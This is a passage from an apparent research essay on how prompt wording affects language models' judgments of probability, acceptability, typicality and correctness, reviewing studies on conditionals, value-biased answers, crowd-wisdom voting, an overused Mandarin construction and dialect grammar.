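In principle, researchers could use the reply about frequency to correct the verdict, much as SLOR uses word frequencies to correct a string probability. On average, frequency changes the verdict by 27.5 points and the other reply by 62, a ratio of about 0.44. Subtracting 0.44 times the second column from the first leaves about 54 and 58 for the correct items and 14 and 11 for the wrong ones. Frequency then has no effect on average, while correctness still makes a difference of about 44 points. But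 the factor of 0.44 might not suit other items, and the method fails if the model gives nearly the same reply to both questions.

Researchers also need an independent measure of how common the items are. If the correct sentences in the common group occur ten times as often as the errors in that group, a model that judges frequency accurately will rate the correct sentences as more common. Correctness would then seem to affect the model's answers about frequency, even though those answers were accurate.

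### Probability and acceptability of conditionals

In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) asked models differently worded questions about the same conditional sentences. "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off" is probable and sensible. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is odd because the socks have nothing to do with the TV, even though the TV probably will be working.

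One study used 144 conditionals set in 12 everyday scenarios. In each conditional, the "if" part supports the "then" part, counts against it or is irrelevant to it. The models rated how probable each conditional was and how acceptable it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Another prompt split the conditional in two. For example, it told the model to suppose that Mark is wearing socks, then asked how probable it is that his TV will be working. This gives the conditional probability without the word "if", which suggests that the two parts are connected.

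The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. Without worked examples in the prompt, changing "probable" to "acceptable" shifted the ratings by only an estimated 3 to 6 points, and the direction of the shift differed between models. With worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, all models rated probability higher than acceptability, by 5 to 12 points.

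People's ratings of probability and acceptability didn't differ significantly either, so this may not be a failure to separate the two properties. People seem to consider relevance even when asked how probable a conditional is. Using a word such as "probable" in the question therefore doesn't guarantee a judgement of probability alone, and splitting the sentence may work better.

Comparing average ratings can also miss an effect of the wording. In both Qwen models, how strongly conditional probability influenced the ratings differed significantly between questions about probability and questions about acceptability. A crossed design can test for this kind of difference.

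The two influences affected the models very differently. The table shows estimates for prompts without examples, from a combined analysis of the probability and acceptability ratings.

| Model | Points added when conditional probability rises from 0 to 100 percent | Points added when the "if" part is supportive instead of irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65 | 1 |
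| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 | 30 |

Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded to relevance here, but with three worked examples in the prompt, a supportive "if" part added 19 points.

Each model's ratings of probability had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.19 with the probabilities it assigned to the strings. "Probable" in this study describes an event, so the experiment compares plausibility with acceptability. A prompt about typicality has to specify whether it means plausibility, frequency in text or common belief.

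### The average, the ideal and the first answer that comes up

Many prompts don't specify any of these properties. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of TV a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. They asked each question in a separate conversation so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones. With the temperature set to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token each time, the replies were 3.5, 2 and 2.5.

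They measure the pull toward the ideal by how far the spontaneous answer has moved from the average:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{average} - \text{spontaneous answer}}{\text{average} - \text{ideal}}$$

A value of 0 means the answer equals the average, and 1 means it equals the ideal. For TV, the value is (3.5 − 2.5)/(3.5 − 2), or about 0.67. GPT-4's spontaneous answer is therefore a poor guide to the average it reports when asked.

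At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4's spontaneous answer was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics, such as exercise, lying and phone use. Sivaprasad and colleagues treat this as significant evidence that the model favors the ideal. But the published answers look suspicious. Of the 36, 32 are between 2.4 and 6, including 3.2 hours of sleep a night and 3.7 calories a day. Most of the ideals are lower than the averages, so a program that always answered "3" would be on the ideal side for 26 topics. Unless the published answers contain errors, they can't show that GPT-4 favored ideals rather than just small numbers.

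A test with an invented hobby, "glubbing", gives better evidence. The prompt listed how many hours a week 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each number. In one version, more glubbing was healthy and earned better grades, and in another it was harmful and earned worse ones. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave numbers close to the real one in both versions. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers shifted toward the ideal, higher in the healthy version and lower in the harmful one. A preference for small numbers can't explain the higher answers.

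A later version, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports a similar bias toward the ideal on topics in public health and economics. On their project page, Sivaprasad and colleagues report that telling the model to correct for this bias only partly reduces it. Asking directly for the average seems safer than asking for a spontaneous answer and then trying to remove the bias.

Estimating typicality by asking one question many times requires the same caution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that these models can state how answers should be distributed but don't reproduce that distribution across separate calls, a problem it links to instruction tuning. For example, a model might say that 60 percent of people would choose tea and 40 percent coffee, yet choose tea almost every time it answers as one person. Researchers who want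 to learn what a model treats as typical should therefore ask it for the percentages.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Asking people both "What is the answer?" and "What will others say?" can help identify the right answer even when most people get it wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

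Prelec and colleagues ask each person to answer a question and to predict how everyone else will answer. Their *surprisingly popular* rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be in the minority. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than predicted.

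To see why this can work, suppose that 90 percent of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would if it weren't. People know both figures but not which case is true, and at first they consider the two cases equally likely. Each person then gets some private evidence and votes based on it.

By Bayes' rule, a yes-voter gives a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 to Philadelphia being the capital. That person therefore predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent yes votes. For a no-voter, the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and the prediction is 66 percent. The average prediction depends on how many people there are of each kind:

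| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 60% | 90% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The majority says yes in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right each time. Everyone's prediction is a mixture of 60 and 90 percent, so it falls between them. The right answer therefore always gets more votes than people predict.

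Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions with different right answers can produce the same votes and levels of confidence, so asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Only people's predictions of how others will answer distinguish the two questions.

On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but 14 percent for general knowledge. The rule can't help if nobody has the relevant evidence, or if the available evidence is misleading.

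These results come from people, and it is unclear how well the rule would work with language models. A researcher could sample a model's answer many times and compare how often it gives each answer with its estimate of how many people would give that answer. Suppose that in 80 percent of samples the model rejects the claim that humans use only ten percent of their brains, but it predicts that only 45 percent of people would reject it. The correct answer, rejecting the claim, would then be the surprisingly popular one.

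But the reasoning behind the rule doesn't apply to repeated samples from one model. The rule assumes that voters have different private evidence, whereas the samples all come from the same training. The model also predicts how people would answer, while the votes are its own samples. Suppose the model names Paris as the capital of France in 97 percent of samples and predicts that 99 percent of people would do so. The rule would reject Paris because the answer gets fewer votes than predicted.

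Using different models as the voters would be closer to the original method. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) combined forecasts from several language models. The best combinations, which a program learned from data, had less error than any individual model, as measured by Brier score (the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, 1 or 0). Different models can therefore contribute different information.

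Douven also found that the gap between large commercial models and smaller local ones shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 percent on questions whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training had ended. Much of the larger models' advantage may therefore have come from outcomes in their training data. The surprisingly popular rule would be difficult to use as well, because each model would have to predict the other models' answers, and models that learned the same misconception from similar text would not have independent evidence against it.

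### Correct but unneeded

Text can be correct and common but still wrong for its context. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) study the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which many readers consider a sign of AI writing. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in their answers as people did in the human texts. The human texts answered different prompts, but the gap is large.

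Peng and colleagues developed a series of questions to assess whether each use of "not X, but Y" is correct and needed, separately from how frequent it is. A use is *defective* if, for example, it rejects something true or attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it. If it isn't defective, the next questions are whether the context gives a reason to consider X and whether rejecting X adds anything new. For example, "the bottleneck is not the processor, but the disk" is useful if someone has just upgraded the processor without success, but unneeded if nobody has mentioned the processor.

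| | Needed | Correct but unneeded | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models (307 uses) | 45.9% | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| People (33 uses) | 63.6% | 33.3% | 3.0% |

A model could therefore truthfully answer "yes" to "Is this correct?" for nearly all of these uses, although more than half of the models' own uses were unnecessary. The comparison with people is less certain because it includes only 33 human uses.

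Peng and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare each "not X, but Y" answer with a version that keeps only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a clear preference for "not X, but Y", its average score was 0.63 when the context gave no reason to mention X, and practically the same when the construction was needed. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was weaker and also didn't depend on whether the construction was needed.

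Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also labeled which uses were needed and which weren't, and people then audited the labels. When asked specific questions about the context, the model drew a distinction that didn't affect its general preference. The audit may have changed some labels, but this contrast suggests that the wording of the task matters a great deal. In one case, about Lionel Messi's World Cup title, a judge called the construction slightly illogical but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. A model asked only which text is better is free to favor familiar style.

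### Which standard "correct" refers to

Like "grammatical", the word "correct" can refer to several standards. A *prescriptive* rule states how people should write, for example that they should use "whom" for an object. Educated speakers often break such rules in conversation. Dialects also have their own grammatical rules, which can differ from the standard language's. In African American English, for example, "be" can mark a habit, so "She be working on Saturdays" means that she usually works on Saturdays.

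| Sentence | Strict prescriptive rules | Educated everyday usage | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who did you invite?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "She be working on Saturdays." | No | No | Yes |
| "She be working right now." | No | No | No |
| "Working she on Saturdays be." | No | No | No |

A model that rejects "Who did you invite?" probably isn't confusing correctness with typicality, since the sentence is very common.

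Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, tested how such wording affects the choice between gendered and gender-neutral terms, such as "congresswoman" and "congressperson", or "she" and singular "they", in nine GPT, Flan-T5 and Llama models from 2024 or earlier. The prompts told a model to assume that it wanted to use language that was "correct" or "natural", or that had one of five other positive qualities. They measured the probability the model then gave the neutral term, and compared this with the results of prompts that asked it to sound conservative or progressive.

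For singular "they", the positive qualities led to choices closer to those for "conservative" than to those for "progressive". For job titles, the results were mixed. When the prompts described political values, such as inclusive language or traditional values, the positive qualities led to choices closer to the conservative ones in almost all cases. Asking for "correct" language can therefore lead a model to apply a contested social standard that the prompt doesn't name.

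This analysis combined all seven qualities, so it doesn't show whether "correct" and "natural" have different effects.

Another experiment by Watson and colleagues comes closer to a paired test. The prompts asked for either the "best" or the "most likely" word to complete a sentence. In all six GPT and Llama models, "best" increased the probability of gender-neutral terms for both job titles and pronouns. The Flan-T5 models had no consistent pattern.

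If we read the regression estimates for text-davinci-002 on the usual log-odds scale, changing "most likely" to "best" raised the probability of singular "they" from about 6 to 10 percent. Stating that the person uses they/them pronouns raised it from 6 to about 91 percent. Asking the model to recommend a word instead of predicting one therefore had some effect, but far less than giving it a fact that determines which pronoun is right for that person. "Best" is also vague, since it can mean polite, clear or accurate.

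None of these experiments tests the same model's judgments of both correctness and frequency for all four combinations of correct or wrong and common or rare. Orth and colleagues vary relevance and the probability of events, Watson and colleagues compare acceptable alternatives, and Peng and colleagues label uses in context. The experiments show that wording can change a model's answers, but they don't show how much typicality still affects its judgments of correctness when it is prompted to ignore typicality.

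Dialect sentences would be a good test. Watson and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one led by Valentin Hofmann and one by Samantha Jackson, as examples of work on models that judge underrepresented dialects ungrammatical. A model may do this because it applies the rules of standard English, because it hasn't learned the dialect's rules, or because the form rarely appears in published text.

Naming the standard in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask whether "She be working on Saturdays" is correct in formal written English, whether it is grammatical in African American English, and how common it is in conversation among speakers of that dialect. Those speakers should supply the reference answers, because published text contains too little everyday speech to determine them.

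Asking the same questions about "She be working right now" would test whether the model has learned the dialect's rules. A model that has learned the rule should reject both sentences as formal English and accept only the one about Saturdays as African American English. If it accepts both as African American English, it may have learned only that the dialect uses "be" differently. If it rejects both even when asked about African American English, its answers still reflect standard English or how rare the form is.
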